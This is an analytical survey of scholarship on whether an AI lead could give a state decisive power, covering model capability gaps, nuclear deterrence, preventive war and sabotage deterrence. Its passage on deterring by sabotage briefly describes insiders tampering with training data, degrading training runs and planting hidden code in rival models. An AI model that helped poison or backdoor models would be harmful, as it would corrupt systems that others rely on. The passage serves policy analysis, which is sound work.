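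Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, doubts that the leading state could win a war easily by using AI to make better or faster decisions. Part of his argument comes from game theory. If you choose heads or tails at random, even the cleverest opponent can guess your choice only half the time, and armies also try to be unpredictable. Horowitz credits Germany's conquest of France in 1940 to a new way of using tanks, aircraft and radios, equipment that both sides had. Weisiger stresses that the German plan was a gamble, because the French and British could have encircled the attackers if they had reacted faster. Even if an AGI chose the best plan available, that plan might still be a gamble that fails.

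As for speed, Weisiger points to Ukraine, where each improvement in drones has led to new jammers and nets. Firepower destroys equipment so fast that an army run by AGI would need constant resupply, and its factories would limit what it could do. Occupation is harder still, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq, where it had all the military power it needed but could not establish the governments it wanted.

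I think Weisiger is persuasive about intelligence on its own, but his point about resupply could also favor the leader. If AI also multiplied the leader's factories, only the leader could replace its losses. His case against a quick victory is therefore much weaker against a state that has already outgrown its rivals.

He is also less sure about cyberspace. He thinks AGI might do far better than people there, although it could not reliably reach systems that are not connected to a network. Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, reportedly found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. Frederick Kempe of the Atlantic Council argued in 2026 that the model was an early sign of a world that favours whoever uses AI first, but a senior American official told him that OpenAI and Google were not far behind.

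### How large is the lead?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its *Open-weight models* (29 May 2026) estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Epoch AI compares that gap of 8 ECI points to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Its earlier estimate was three months and 7 points, so the lag has not shrunk, though a one-month change may not be meaningful.

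Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models, so the gap between open-weight and closed models is a rough guide to China's position. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found in June 2026 that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had matched an OpenAI model 3.4 months older. But GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a composite index, compared with 60 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A month later the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish, Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 and the slightly older Claude Opus 4.8 on 30. Companies choose benchmarks that flatter them, so the real gap is probably wider. Public comparisons also miss models that laboratories withhold from the public, such as Mythos, to which Anthropic restricted access.

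Among American companies, OpenAI led in AI with GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic was ahead on yaroslavvb's index in June 2026. This suggests that leads are hard to keep, but it is weaker evidence about the balance between countries, because staff and ideas move more easily between neighbouring companies than between countries.

The United States seems to have a larger lead in compute than in models. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz and colleagues estimated that it had about three quarters of the computing power in their sample of large AI clusters, while China had 15 percent. The sample covered only a small part of the world's total, and it is quickly becoming outdated because the stock of AI chips more than triples every year. If compute limits progress, export controls could prolong the American lead, even though secrecy could not.

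### Is AI research already accelerating itself?

A four-month lag matters little at a steady pace of progress but would matter more if progress sped up. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimate about a 60 percent chance that fully automated AI research would compress more than three years of progress into one. At that pace, a rival four months behind would be missing at least a year's worth of progress at today's rate.

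Cunningham and colleagues work out what it would take for AI progress to keep accelerating with no increase in researchers or chips. In their model better algorithms produce more capable AI, which adds to research effort, which produces better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if three numbers multiply to more than one:

- The return to research is about 1, because research inputs and the efficiency of algorithms have both roughly tripled each year.
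- The response of capability to more efficient algorithms is about 6.5, measured on the ECI scale.
- The extra research effort from one more ECI point is unknown. It would have to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent.

To estimate the unknown number, they note that Anthropic's best model gained 16 ECI points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is too low. They also think the engineers probably overestimated the gain.

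This is weak reassurance. The 9 percent is an average since early 2025, and if each point has been worth more than the one before, the latest could be worth well over 9 percent. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. Using that estimate, and keeping the same figure for growth in research inputs, lowers the threshold to about 7 percent, which the 9 percent average would exceed.

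Even a self-sustaining acceleration could stop early if chips for experiments ran short or the easier improvements ran out. It could also stay narrow. AI might become superb at mathematics and optimising code, where a computer can check the answer, but do little for the rest of the economy. A narrow acceleration could still affect the balance of power if it included cyberattack, but it would not produce the growth rates in the worked example.

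### Would a lead too large to balance bring peace?

After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States was the only great power, a condition political scientists call unipolarity, and no other state balanced against it. William Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999) that the American lead had passed a threshold beyond which even a large coalition would probably fail, and whoever moved first would face American hostility alone. If the lead had been below that threshold, each new ally would have improved a coalition's chances. Geography also helped the United States, because a challenger in Europe or Asia would alarm its neighbours long before it could threaten a country across an ocean.

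The United States had only about a quarter of world output at the time, so a state does not need half to be dominant. If its rivals stayed divided, a state that gained from AI could pass Wohlforth's threshold sooner than the worked example suggests. But China rose even though the United States had passed that threshold. Christopher Layne predicted in *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993) that new great powers would emerge by about 2010, and he was roughly right about one of them, China.

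Wohlforth expected unipolarity to be peaceful, since the leading state has no equal to fight and everyone knows who would win. Nuno Monteiro disagreed in *Unrest Assured* (2011). He argued that unipolarity may prevent war between great powers, but nothing restrains the leading state from attacking weaker ones, and those it threatens have no powerful protector. By his count, the United States was at war in thirteen of the twenty-two years after the Cold War ended.

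Hal Brands, a historian at Johns Hopkins University, is more optimistic about AI. In a book he edited in 2026, he writes that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage". Alnajar, who reviewed the book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, notes that one contributor, Mark Leonard, expects AI to become a commodity and the advantage of being first to vanish. Brands also writes that first movers are "eventually overtaken", but he applies this only to America's rivals. The book has no Chinese or Indian authors to describe how American advantage looks from their countries.

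Brands's argument requires the American lead to last and to calm other states rather than frighten them. Open models trail closed ones by a few months, which is evidence against the first condition unless compute or accelerating research widens the gap. On the second, Monteiro argued in his later book, *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), that nuclear-armed states can tolerate a dominant power as long as it lets their economies grow, but will arm against it if it tries to hold them back. With its controls on chip exports, the United States is trying to hold back what may become the most important part of China's economy. If Monteiro is right, the policy most likely to preserve the American lead also gives China a strong reason to balance against the United States.

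## Could superintelligence defeat nuclear deterrence?

Monteiro's view that nuclear-armed states can tolerate a dominant power holds only if they can destroy its cities even while losing on the battlefield. As long as they can, a country that has outgrown all its rivals still cannot safely invade China or Russia. If AI removes that ability, the leading country could threaten the others with nuclear attack without fearing retaliation, which would give it a decisive strategic advantage.

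In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the Stanford political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea to show how much nuclear weapons can protect a weak state. North Korea has 7 percent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. Before 1945, such a country would have been almost helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. North Korea's nuclear weapons now make an invasion too dangerous, and America's far larger forces have not persuaded the Kim family to give them up. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. He compares a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each government bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so a weaker state can outbid a stronger one if it cares more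 about the outcome.

Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told the careers-advice group 80,000 Hours in a 2026 interview that an attacker could defeat a second strike in three ways. It could find and destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could also stop the order to retaliate from getting through, or shoot down the rival's missiles in flight.

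### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

An attacker already knows where a rival's missile silos are, because silos cannot move. Submarines on patrol and the missiles that Russia and China carry on large trucks are much harder to find.

Seawater blocks radar, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Modern submarines are so quiet that two, one British and one French, collided in the Atlantic in 2009. AI might find them by combining clues too faint to be useful separately, such as a sound, a small disturbance in the local magnetic field, and a slight surface wake that a radar satellite picks up. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, writes in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) that satellites that measure depth with lasers could also detect a submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, and that underwater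 drones could then follow it.

A country can jam the sensors searching for its submarines or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers. Russia and China can keep their submarines close to home, where their own ships and sensors protect them. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests sending out drones that imitate a missile submarine. A colleague of Fearon's proposes basing missile submarines in Lake Superior and Lake Baikal, beyond the reach of foreign navies. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, points out that the drones used to search for submarines have little room for batteries and cannot easily communicate underwater.

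Submarines were once more vulnerable. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through the narrow waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. Winter-Levy says that it never tracked them well enough for a splendid first strike. Pimpale finds the same history more alarming in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, writing that the Americans could follow almost all Soviet missile submarines and that a secret 1983 study found that, under generous assumptions, a new missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. No president attempted such a strike, so even a promising estimate was not enough to lead to an attack.

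AI is better suited to finding missile trucks, because satellites already collect more images than human analysts can study. Software that searched them all could greatly shrink the area an attacker would have to bombard. But the defender can hide its trucks under netting or in tunnels, build dummy ones, and move the real ones at night or under cloud. Horowitz adds that an attacker has to pass a truck's position to a weapon, and the truck may drive away before the weapon arrives. These precautions work only if the trucks are on the roads, and in peacetime Russia and China keep most of theirs in garrisons, where a surprise attack could catch them.

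### How reliable would a first strike have to be?

As calculated earlier, an attacker with a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 200 hidden weapons has almost no chance of destroying them all. AI could improve those odds. Against 100 launchers, again assuming independence, a 99 percent chance of destroying each gives about a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. A 99.9 percent chance raises that to about 90 percent, which still leaves about a one-in-ten risk of retaliation.

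| Attacker's chance against each launcher | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 200 survives |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 82% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 98% |

Building more launchers helps a great deal against an attacker with a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, but very little if that chance is 99.99 percent. Against the more capable attacker, a defender would do better to make each launcher harder to find.

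The launchers' fates would not be independent if launchers of the same model shared a flaw in their radios or engines. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the attacker has found such a flaw and destroys every launcher, and a 10 percent chance that it is mistaken and has only a 90 percent chance of destroying each one. Its overall chance of destroying any one launcher is still 99 percent, but its chance of destroying all 100 is now 90 percent, compared with 37 percent if their fates were independent.

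The shared flaw also makes failure worse. If the attacker is mistaken about it, about ten launchers survive on average, and the attacker may not discover the mistake until they fire. A fault in its own targeting software could have the same effect. Defenders can protect themselves by owning several kinds of weapon with little in common. The United States spreads its weapons across silos, submarines and bombers partly for this reason, while Britain relies on submarines alone.

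### Stopping the order to retaliate

Nuclear forces also need warning sensors, command posts and communications. Lalwani counts more than 150 such systems in the United States alone. An AI-assisted cyberattack might blind some sensors or delay an order. Winter-Levy considers this the most plausible way for AI to weaken deterrence, and the hardest to assess. Pimpale thinks AI is unlikely to hack a warning system outright, but that the skill at finding software flaws shown by Anthropic's Mythos could help an attacker confuse the system or make its operators doubt it.

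A cyberattack that delayed the defender's communications would be useful mainly as part of a larger operation, because the attacker would still have to find and hit the missiles before the defender restored communications. Governments also protect nuclear command networks more carefully than almost any others. They run several in parallel on different software and keep the most important parts disconnected from outside networks. Some command bunkers are 700 metres underground. An attacker could not test its methods on the real network without appearing to start a war, and the defender could use AI to find and repair flaws in it first.

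Some countries have also prepared to retaliate after losing their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if he concludes that the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, which by most accounts would have passed launch authority down to local commanders if the general staff stopped answering. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect more countries to consider such arrangements if AI seems about to threaten their arsenals. They mention "dead hand" systems that would launch automatically unless somebody cancelled the launch at regular intervals. Such systems would make retaliation more certain but would also increase the risk of accidental nuclear war.

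### Shooting down the missiles

A missile takes about half an hour to fly between the United States and Russia or China. It travels at up to 20 times the speed of sound and can release decoys that look like warheads to radar. AI could predict the missile's path. It might also learn to recognise decoys, but for that it would need good data on how they behave, which rivals have strong reasons to hide or falsify.

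The number of interceptors available per incoming missile matters even more than their accuracy. The United States has 44 interceptors for long-range missiles, and Pimpale gives each a 55 percent chance of success. If 11 missiles were coming, the United States could fire four interceptors at each and would have about a 63 percent chance of stopping them all, assuming independent shots, one warhead per missile and no decoys. If 22 were coming, it could fire only two at each, and the chance would fall below 1 percent.

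Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile soon after launch, before it releases decoys. But satellites keep moving, so a country needs a great many to have enough within range of a launch. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, puts the number at more than 1,600 for a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile.

A missile shield is far more useful to a country that strikes first. In the earlier example, each of the 100 launchers holds one missile, and the first strike has a 99 percent chance of destroying each launcher. Adding a shield that stops 95 percent of the surviving missiles raises the chance that none gets through from 37 percent to 95 percent. The same shield facing all 100 missiles would almost certainly let some through. Missile defences are therefore a clear case of the security dilemma, because they will alarm rivals even when a government builds them purely for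 protection.

A state can also deliver a nuclear bomb without a missile. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently partly because it worries about American missile defence. Fearon suggests that a desperate state could smuggle small bombs into its rival's cities, much as traffickers smuggle drugs. This would be a dangerous way to deter an attack, since a war might start if the rival found one of the bombs.

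### The case that AI could break deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that superintelligence could speed up all military invention. They distinguish two levels of advantage it might bring. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while leaving nuclear deterrence intact. Their examples include next-generation drones and a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at the holder's mercy. It might come from the ability to find hidden submarines, near-perfect missile defence, or "unknown unknowns". Because this prospect worries them, they want states to deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

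The two levels are hard to separate, because a nuclear-armed government whose electricity, water and hospitals had all failed might decide that its survival was at stake and threaten nuclear retaliation. A cyberweapon that could cause such failures would be safe to use only against countries without nuclear weapons, or on a much smaller scale.

Hendrycks and his co-authors list possible weapons but say little about how a country would build them. Pimpale, who is more specific, argues that a disarming strike has been too expensive rather than physically impossible, and that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of military hardware tenfold by automating design, systems engineering and paperwork. The leading country could then afford radar satellites, underwater drones and, in the longer version of his argument, about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller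 warheads, which might reduce the deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less morally reluctant to strike. The lagging country could build more weapons, but each would cost more to build than the leader would spend to counter it. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years.

Pimpale's own figures make a tenfold saving look difficult. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and development make up 28 to 48 percent of spending, and sales and administration another 21 or 22 percent. If AI did all that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and components. Pimpale argues that components are expensive largely because of the engineering behind them. He gives the example of a device that satellites use to find their orientation,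 which can cost over $100,000 but contain a few thousand dollars' worth of parts. His argument is plausible, but the saving would have to extend through the whole supply chain.

Even a tenfold cut in the cost of interceptors might not be enough to favour missile defence. To illustrate why defence has been at a disadvantage, Pimpale supposes that an interceptor costs $10 million and the missile it stops costs $1 million. A tenfold cut would only make the two costs equal, and decoys are cheaper than either. In his example of costs favouring defence, the interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredfold reduction.

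The plan also needs surprise and a missile shield. It works best in peacetime, when most trucks are in garrisons, most submarines are in port, and missiles from submarines near the coast could land in under ten minutes. But other countries would notice 100,000 interceptors going into orbit, and a worried rival could send out its trucks and put more submarines to sea long before the shield was ready. Pimpale suggests disguising orbital weapons as data centres, but a disguise on this scale would have to fool foreign spies for years.

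### Could an attacker be sure?

Fearon thinks that even if the hardware were cheap, an attacker's main problem would still be getting thousands of uncertain steps to go right together without a rehearsal. Engineers can't improve a first strike the way they improve an air traffic system, by watching it run every day, because it happens only once. An AI could simulate the attack, but the simulation would rest on guesses about a rival's secrets, and its users would have no good way to check its estimate of the probability of success. Lalwani asks whether a president would accept without question an AI system's locations for all of China's nuclear weapons.

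This argument is more convincing about the whole attack than about its parts. A state can track submarines for months and check its records against their return to port, and it can test interceptors on its own missiles. But it cannot practise hitting every target in another country within the same few minutes, so a leader might reasonably trust each part of the plan and still doubt that the whole would work.

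Fearon also expects disagreements within factories and military units to slow any new weapon. The same disagreements would slow the defender's countermeasures, so the delay protects deterrence only if the countermeasures are simpler than the weapons they counter. This is true of netting and dummy trucks but not of a new class of submarine.

Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation makes a stronger claim in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023). According to Fearon, Geist uses results from theoretical computer science to argue that no computer could solve the sensor problem of a splendid first strike. The attacker has to work out which readings from different sensors come from the same object. If three sensors each detect 20 objects, there are about 6 × 10^36 ways to match their readings, and decoys add more.

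Such results usually concern exact answers to the hardest cases, and computers often find good approximations to problems they cannot solve exactly. An approximation is less useful to an attacker who must find every submarine, since a single one might carry as many as 200 warheads by Winter-Levy's estimate. And if a dummy truck gives off the same signals as a real launcher, more computing power will not help an attacker tell them apart. AI can help to make such dummies, so the Modern War Institute expects it to assist hiders as well as finders, and thinks that any lead may be brief and hard to measure. That uncertainty could make governments build more weapons, but it could also make them less willing to strike first.

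Winter-Levy and Lalwani also expect deterrence to survive if AI advances slowly enough for defenders to respond. But Lalwani concedes that a very fast advance "could really change the calculus".

### Can anyone set limits on superintelligence?

One objection is that people devised all these countermeasures, and a superintelligence might find a method no person has considered. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Fearon compares this kind of argument to Calvinball, the game in *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go along. If a superintelligence can do anything physics allows, no defence is worth building. Racing to build one would not make sense either, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

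Fearon argues that a superintelligence could not break the laws of physics, predict the outcome of a long chain of complicated events, or guess which route a general will choose by tossing a coin in private. The coin toss prevents an enemy from predicting where missile trucks will go, but an enemy with good enough sensors could watch them. How well a launcher can hide therefore depends on what sensors can detect, and AI might improve those sensors.

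As the rejoinder says, nobody can prove deterrence safe from unknown inventions. But not knowing what a superintelligence could do is not evidence that it could disarm a nuclear power, and the attacking government would share much of this uncertainty. Its leaders would have to risk their own cities on a method they might not understand, recommended by a system whose judgement they could not test in advance. They might do so if its advice had proved reliable for years, but rivals could use those years to respond.

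*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* makes a more modest case that superintelligence could defeat deterrence if progress were fast enough. If the United States had suddenly acquired modern long-range missiles in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers, it would have been strongly tempted to strike first. Slower progress gave the Soviet Union time to adapt. The post argues that deterrence will again give countries time to adapt, but that only those with their own AI will be able to use it. It therefore predicts that China will keep its deterrent. Russia, with almost no AI industry, could decline until nuclear weapons were its only remaining source of influence, and the smaller nuclear powers could become vassals.

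This slow decline is more plausible than a sudden disarming strike. It is still uncertain, because a poor country can keep a deterrent for a long time if hiding weapons remains much cheaper than finding them. North Korea built its arsenal against the wishes of far richer countries.

### What deterrence would not protect

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND list five problems that AGI could pose for national security: the sudden appearance of "wonder weapons", a shift in the global balance of power, non-experts able to make weapons of mass destruction, AI systems that themselves threaten security, and a less stable world. Fearon considers the first two too unlikely to justify an intensive arms race or a pre-emptive attack. He worries more about amateurs with dangerous pathogens and, to some extent, about instability. He takes no position on the threat from AI systems themselves.

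He is probably too quick to dismiss a shift in the balance of power. He shows that conquering a nuclear-armed state would remain very dangerous, but only nine states have nuclear weapons. The other states depend on their own armies or on a nuclear ally's promise to risk its cities for them.

Goldstein and Salib explain why such protection has limits. American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine. The invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States, so an American threat to start a nuclear war over it would not have been believable. The side with better conventional forces can generally expect to win such conflicts. A country that led in AGI might therefore fight and win more proxy wars without invading a nuclear power. If China won the race, the United States could still defend its own territory but might be unable to prevent Chinese expansion in the South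 China Sea.

The result would be much like subnuclear dominance, but the leader would not need to find any submarines. How far that dominance would extend depends partly on whether AI makes conquest easier. Fearon guesses that better sensors and more accurate weapons will favour defenders, because attackers have to cross open ground, and he cites Ukraine's use of drones to slow the Russian advance. If he is right, small countries with enough of these weapons could resist longer than Goldstein and Salib expect.

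The leader could also pressure nuclear powers with a series of demands, each too small to justify a nuclear war. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes this strategy and its main weakness, which is that nobody knows in advance which demand will provoke a war. National leaders sometimes tolerate a great deal and then react violently to a small insult.

### How insecure states might use AI

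In a 2026 article, Horowitz argues that the more confident a nuclear power is that its weapons would survive an attack, the less likely it is to use AI in its own forces in ways that could let a crisis escalate at machine speed. Automation can make a response faster but also less reliable. A state with secure submarines can wait to find out what has happened, while one that fears losing its leaders and launchers within minutes has more reason to accept the risk of error.

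In 1983, a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly decided that it had malfunctioned. An automated system, or an officer who trusted the computer more, might have passed the warning on.

Horowitz presents this as a theoretical expectation and says there is not yet enough evidence to test it. A few cases fit the expectation. The United States, whose second-strike forces are among the most secure, promised in 2022 to keep a human involved in every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. Russia is weaker in conventional forces and has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons. North Korea, which is weaker still, announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

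But Russia and North Korea are also autocracies, and Horowitz notes that autocrats may like automation because they distrust their own officers. China complicates both explanations, because it is an autocracy with a much smaller arsenal than Russia's, yet in 2024 it agreed with the United States that humans should control nuclear weapons. If Horowitz is right that insecurity leads states to automate, a country that used AI to hunt its rival's submarines would give that rival a reason to automate its launches. The hunting country's own cities would then be in more danger, perhaps years before it could carry out a disarming strike.

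## Would fear of falling behind lead states to attack first?

A government that expects a rival's AI to expose its nuclear forces could automate its launches, but it could also attack the rival's AI programme before the danger arrives. Such a preventive war is hard to explain, because war destroys lives and wealth that both sides would rather keep, and the government could try to negotiate over the future threat instead. Whether AI makes such attacks likely depends on why the negotiation would fail.

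### Why promises fail when power shifts

James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that war is puzzling even between enemies, because both sides could do better by agreeing to a peaceful division. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, each would lose 0.1 by fighting, and one has a 60 percent chance of winning it. War is then worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to that state and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 to its rival. Both would be better off with any peaceful division that gives the first state between 0.5 and 0.7 and its rival the rest.

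Fearon found three reasons why rational governments might still fight. Each may hide or exaggerate its strength, so the other misjudges what it would accept. The prize may be impossible to divide. Or one side may be unable to bind itself to the deal, which is the commitment problem that contributed to the Baruch Plan's failure. Robert Powell argued in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that an indivisible prize is really a commitment problem too, because two states that trusted each other to honour the result could toss a coin for it. He also showed that a large and rapid shift in power can cause war even if both governments know each other's strength exactly.

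Suppose two states dispute a prize that yields 1 a year, and both value next year's yield at 0.95 of this year's. They can fight only once, and the winner keeps the prize from then on. The declining state has a 0.6 chance of winning if it fights this year, but only 0.1 from next year. Its rival wants to avoid war this year but can offer at most this year's entire yield. Next year the rival will be stronger, so it will concede only what the declining state could expect to gain by fighting then.

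Suppose the prize lasts two years. If the declining state fights now, it has a 0.6 chance of winning a prize worth 1.95, so fighting is worth 1.17 minus the cost of war. If it accepts its rival's best offer instead, it gets 1 this year. A war next year would be worth only 0.1 minus its cost, so if war costs more than 0.1, the declining state will have no credible threat to fight and will get nothing more. Fighting now is therefore better for it than accepting the offer if war costs less than about 0.17.

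The result changes greatly if the shift is permanent and the yields continue forever. Together, the yields are then worth 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 20 = 12 minus the losses from war, and the rival still cannot offer more than 1 before the balance changes. Fighting now is therefore better if those losses are below 11, or 55% of the prize's value.

Both states would prefer a deal. If each would lose 5 by fighting, the rival could promise the declining state 35 percent of the yield every year. That would be worth 7 to the declining state, the same as fighting, and would leave the rival with 13 instead of the 3 it could expect from war. But from next year the declining state could no longer gain by fighting, so the rival would have no reason to keep its promise. Both know this today, so they fight and lose 10 between them.

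| What the declining state expects | War now pays if it costs less than |
|---|---|
| Two-year prize; chance of winning falls to 0.1 next year | 0.17 |
| Endless prize; one-in-ten risk of that fall, otherwise no change | about 5 |
| Endless prize; chance certain to fall to 0.1 next year | 11 |
| Endless prize; chance falls by 0.05 a year for ten years | 11 |
| Endless prize; chance falls by 0.02 a year for 25 years | War never pays |

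Belief in a permanent AI lead is therefore very dangerous, even if leaders are not sure of it. Spreading the shift in power over ten years does not help, because the declining state still loses more bargaining power each year than its rival can make up for in that year. Spreading it over 25 years removes the problem, because the rival can compensate for each year's loss as it occurs. Great powers have usually risen at about this pace.

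The example exaggerates the danger by assuming that a stronger rival will eventually take everything. Between nuclear powers, that assumption holds only if the rival can carry out a disarming strike, so the case for preventive war depends heavily on whether leaders think such a strike is feasible.

Nuclear weapons also make attacking riskier. Suppose a nuclear war would do 200 units of harm, ten times the most the prize could be worth. An attack with no other downside would then be worthwhile only if the risk of nuclear escalation were below 11/200, or 5.5 percent. The historical record fits this. Israel bombed nuclear facilities in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's in 2025, but none of those countries had nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes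 on the Soviet Union, and that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but the United States carried out neither attack.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman apply similar reasoning to the leading state. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), they argue that a government would race for superintelligence only if it believed that winning would bring decisive power. But a rival that shared this belief would have strong reason to stop it, which makes the race extremely dangerous. They think the two governments face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back if it were confident that the other would too. The argument depends on both governments holding the same belief, because a state whose rivals thought superintelligence was fantasy might be able to race without interference.

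### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and his co-authors hope that the temptation to attack can make relations among states more stable. They reason that a rival that builds superintelligence may lose control of it, which endangers everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. A state that is behind will therefore try to disable the rival's project. A leader that foresees this will hold back, because it has little to gain from trying to build superintelligence. They call this condition mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and they believe it already exists.

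A state could escalate through five levels of action:

1. It spies on the project to learn what to target. An unknown flaw in iPhones or in Slack, the office messaging service, would be enough to watch most AI companies.
2. It sabotages the project secretly. Insiders tamper with training data, or hackers degrade the training so that the finished model disappoints. Training is unpredictable even when nobody interferes, so the developers may not realise that anyone has.
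3. It attacks openly through computer networks, for instance by disabling a data centre's cooling or a nearby power station.
4. It bombs data centres or the plants that power them.
5. It threatens targets that have nothing to do with AI, or starts a wider war.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare secret sabotage to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. They think bombing would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that the leading state could protect itself by building underground, which would take three to five times as long as normal construction and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Rivals could sabotage the site during excavation, and insiders and hackers could still compromise it afterwards.

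Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to keep AI projects vulnerable to sabotage. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences, because a state that felt protected might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues propose similar understandings not to fortify data centres. They also want governments to explain which actions would provoke which responses, build large data centres far from cities, and distinguish projects that threaten the balance from those that only run consumer services. In their view, the threat of sabotage would give states leverage to demand inspections, and the standoff should eventually give way to a verified agreement under which AI can advance more safely.

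Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, splits the forecast into three claims, assuming the United States leads in AI. He gives a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 percent chance that China will attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If such an attack happens, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three probabilities gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as described.

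Delaney presents these estimates as personal judgements. They imply a roughly 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down. That outcome need not be a world war, since the Americans might keep building despite the attack. But on his numbers, a confrontation continues in two cases for every three in which the threat succeeds.

### Would sabotage deter anyone?

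Michael Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts that spies could judge a rival's progress well enough to justify starting a war. Delaney replies that American AI companies are unlikely to keep Chinese intelligence out, and that an intelligence explosion lasting months or years would leave time to notice it. But he concedes that watching a technology is much easier than predicting its effects. Prediction is the more serious difficulty. A spy could steal every document in a laboratory and still not learn whether the next model will give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, because its builders would not know either.

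There is also no obvious moment to act. A nuclear launch is a single event, but computing capacity and the size of training runs can grow gradually, so no particular increase makes a response necessary. Delaney answers that vague threats can still deter. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian aircraft must do to be shot down, yet Russia would probably be bolder if it knew NATO would not respond. An early cyberattack could also show what the attacker will not tolerate.

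The comparison with aircraft is imperfect, because a NATO government that hesitates can respond to the next incursion, while a state worried about superintelligence may think it has only one chance to act. Mazarr points out that a rival that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack. A government that believed this, and could not tell how close the rival was, would have reason to attack early. Mazarr fears that each side would study the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia".

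Critics and supporters also disagree about how much damage sabotage would do. Mazarr says that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. But an attacker might not need to hit them all, since much of the most advanced computing is in a few large sites. Delaney thinks that moving the work underground or spreading it across many places would also slow the leader down. He adds that China could plant hidden code in American models, or merely claim to have done so. American commanders might then hesitate to trust those models in war, and a decisive advantage would have to come from using them there.

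Even successful sabotage only delays a rival's project. Chinese models have recently trailed American ones by only a few months, so a six-month delay to American projects could put China ahead. The United States would then have the same reason to sabotage China. Delaney therefore expects that China would have to slow its own projects too, and thinks it might agree to do so if it feared superintelligence enough to attack over it. That agreement would face the usual commitment problem unless each side could check that the other was complying.

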